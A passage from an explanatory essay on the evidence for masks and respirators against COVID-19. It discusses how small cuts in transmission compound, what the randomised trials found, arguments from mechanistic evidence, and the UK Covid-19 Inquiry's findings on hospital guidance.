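There are about 80% fewer new cases in the tenth generation, which for the original strain would come after about seven weeks. Over all ten generations, there are 64% fewer cases in total.

How much a 15% cut in transmission reduces total infections depends on the value of R before the cut. The simplest epidemic model assumes that everyone mixes at random and that nobody catches the disease twice. In this model, with an R of 1.2, 31% of the population eventually become infected, and the cut reduces this to 4%. With an R of 3, the same cut reduces it only from 94% to 90%. The cut still delays infections, which mattered a lot in 2020 because vaccines were on the way. It helps most when other measures have already brought R close to 1.

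The confidence interval for the pooled Cochrane result for illness, 0.95, just includes a 15% reduction. So the trials can't rule out an effect that could turn a growing outbreak into a nearly stable one.

This isn't evidence that masks have such an effect. A 5% cut in transmission would also compound, to about 40% fewer new cases in the tenth generation, but an effect of zero would remain zero. The Bangladeshi trial followed whole villages long enough to include several generations of infection, so its 9% reduction should already include any compounding within the villages. The effect in each generation may well have been smaller than 9%, although infections brought in from outside would hide some of the benefit.

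### Whether to wait for trials

The health researcher Trisha Greenhalgh thinks officials asked for the wrong kind of evidence. In April 2020 she and her colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that the public should wear masks as a precaution, since masks might save many lives and would do little harm. In a longer argument from 2021, which the post on Gelman's blog summarises, she said that officials began with the droplet theory and treated the lack of mask trials as a reason to keep playing down aerosols. Many people then took the Danish trial, which she considered ten times too small, as proof that masks fail. In her view, they trusted the neat "bricks" of randomised trials and neglected "the odd-shaped dry stones of mechanistic evidence", which evidence-based medicine had long ranked low.

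CATA (2025), an alliance campaigning for British health workers that Barry Jones chaired, complains that the standard was one-sided. It says the officials who wrote the guidance for hospitals wanted randomised trials before they would accept aerosol spread, but produced no evidence of their own for the droplet theory.

This criticism is convincing about how the virus spreads. Nobody could ethically have run a trial that exposed people to infected air, and the physics, the outbreaks and the difference between indoor and outdoor transmission were enough to show that it spreads through the air. Taking precautions was also easy, at least where that meant opening a window, and Hill would have acted on slight evidence in such a case.

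Evidence about mechanism is less convincing on what mask policies achieve. A laboratory can measure how much aerosol a mask stops, but people take masks off to eat, wear them under their noses, and catch the virus at home. If a mask stops half of the aerosol and people wear it during 40% of the time they are at risk, it removes only 20% of their exposure, and nobody knows exactly how infections depend on exposure. One reader of Gelman's blog thought it obvious that masks reduce transmission at least slightly and wanted to know by how much. He defended trials because they limit how large or small the effect could plausibly be, and recalled that early observational studies had suggested much bigger benefits than trials later found.

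Respirators for hospital staff are the hardest case to judge. They filter far better than surgical masks, so the argument from mechanism is strong. In a 2022 trial of 1,009 health workers by Loeb and colleagues, 10.5% of those assigned surgical masks caught COVID-19, compared with 9.3% of those assigned N95 respirators. The hazard ratio was 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.69, so surgical masks might have been much worse than respirators or somewhat better. Some of the workers also probably caught the virus outside work.

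When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry announced its report on hospitals in March, it said the early guidance was flawed because it assumed contact transmission and failed to consider how far aerosols spread the virus (*We coped, but only just*, 2026). But according to Tonkin (2026), in *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*, the inquiry found no conclusive evidence to support campaigners' calls to give FFP3 respirators to health workers generally, which disappointed the British Medical Association. Jefferson had answered the inquiry's previous report with an essay subtitled "Transmitting uncertainty" (Jefferson (2025), in *Reflections on the Covid Inquiry Module 2 Report*).

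The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2026), recommends that hospital guidance in a future pandemic allow for "all plausible routes of transmission until sufficient evidence emerges to rule out specific routes". That would have prevented the mistake about aerosols. It could also keep hospitals scrubbing surfaces for a long time, because evidence can show that a route is rare but seldom rules it out. Precautions against a plausible route should probably be scaled back as estimates of its share of infections fall, and the most expensive or disruptive ones, such as giving every worker a respirator or closing a subway, need better evidence than opening a window does.
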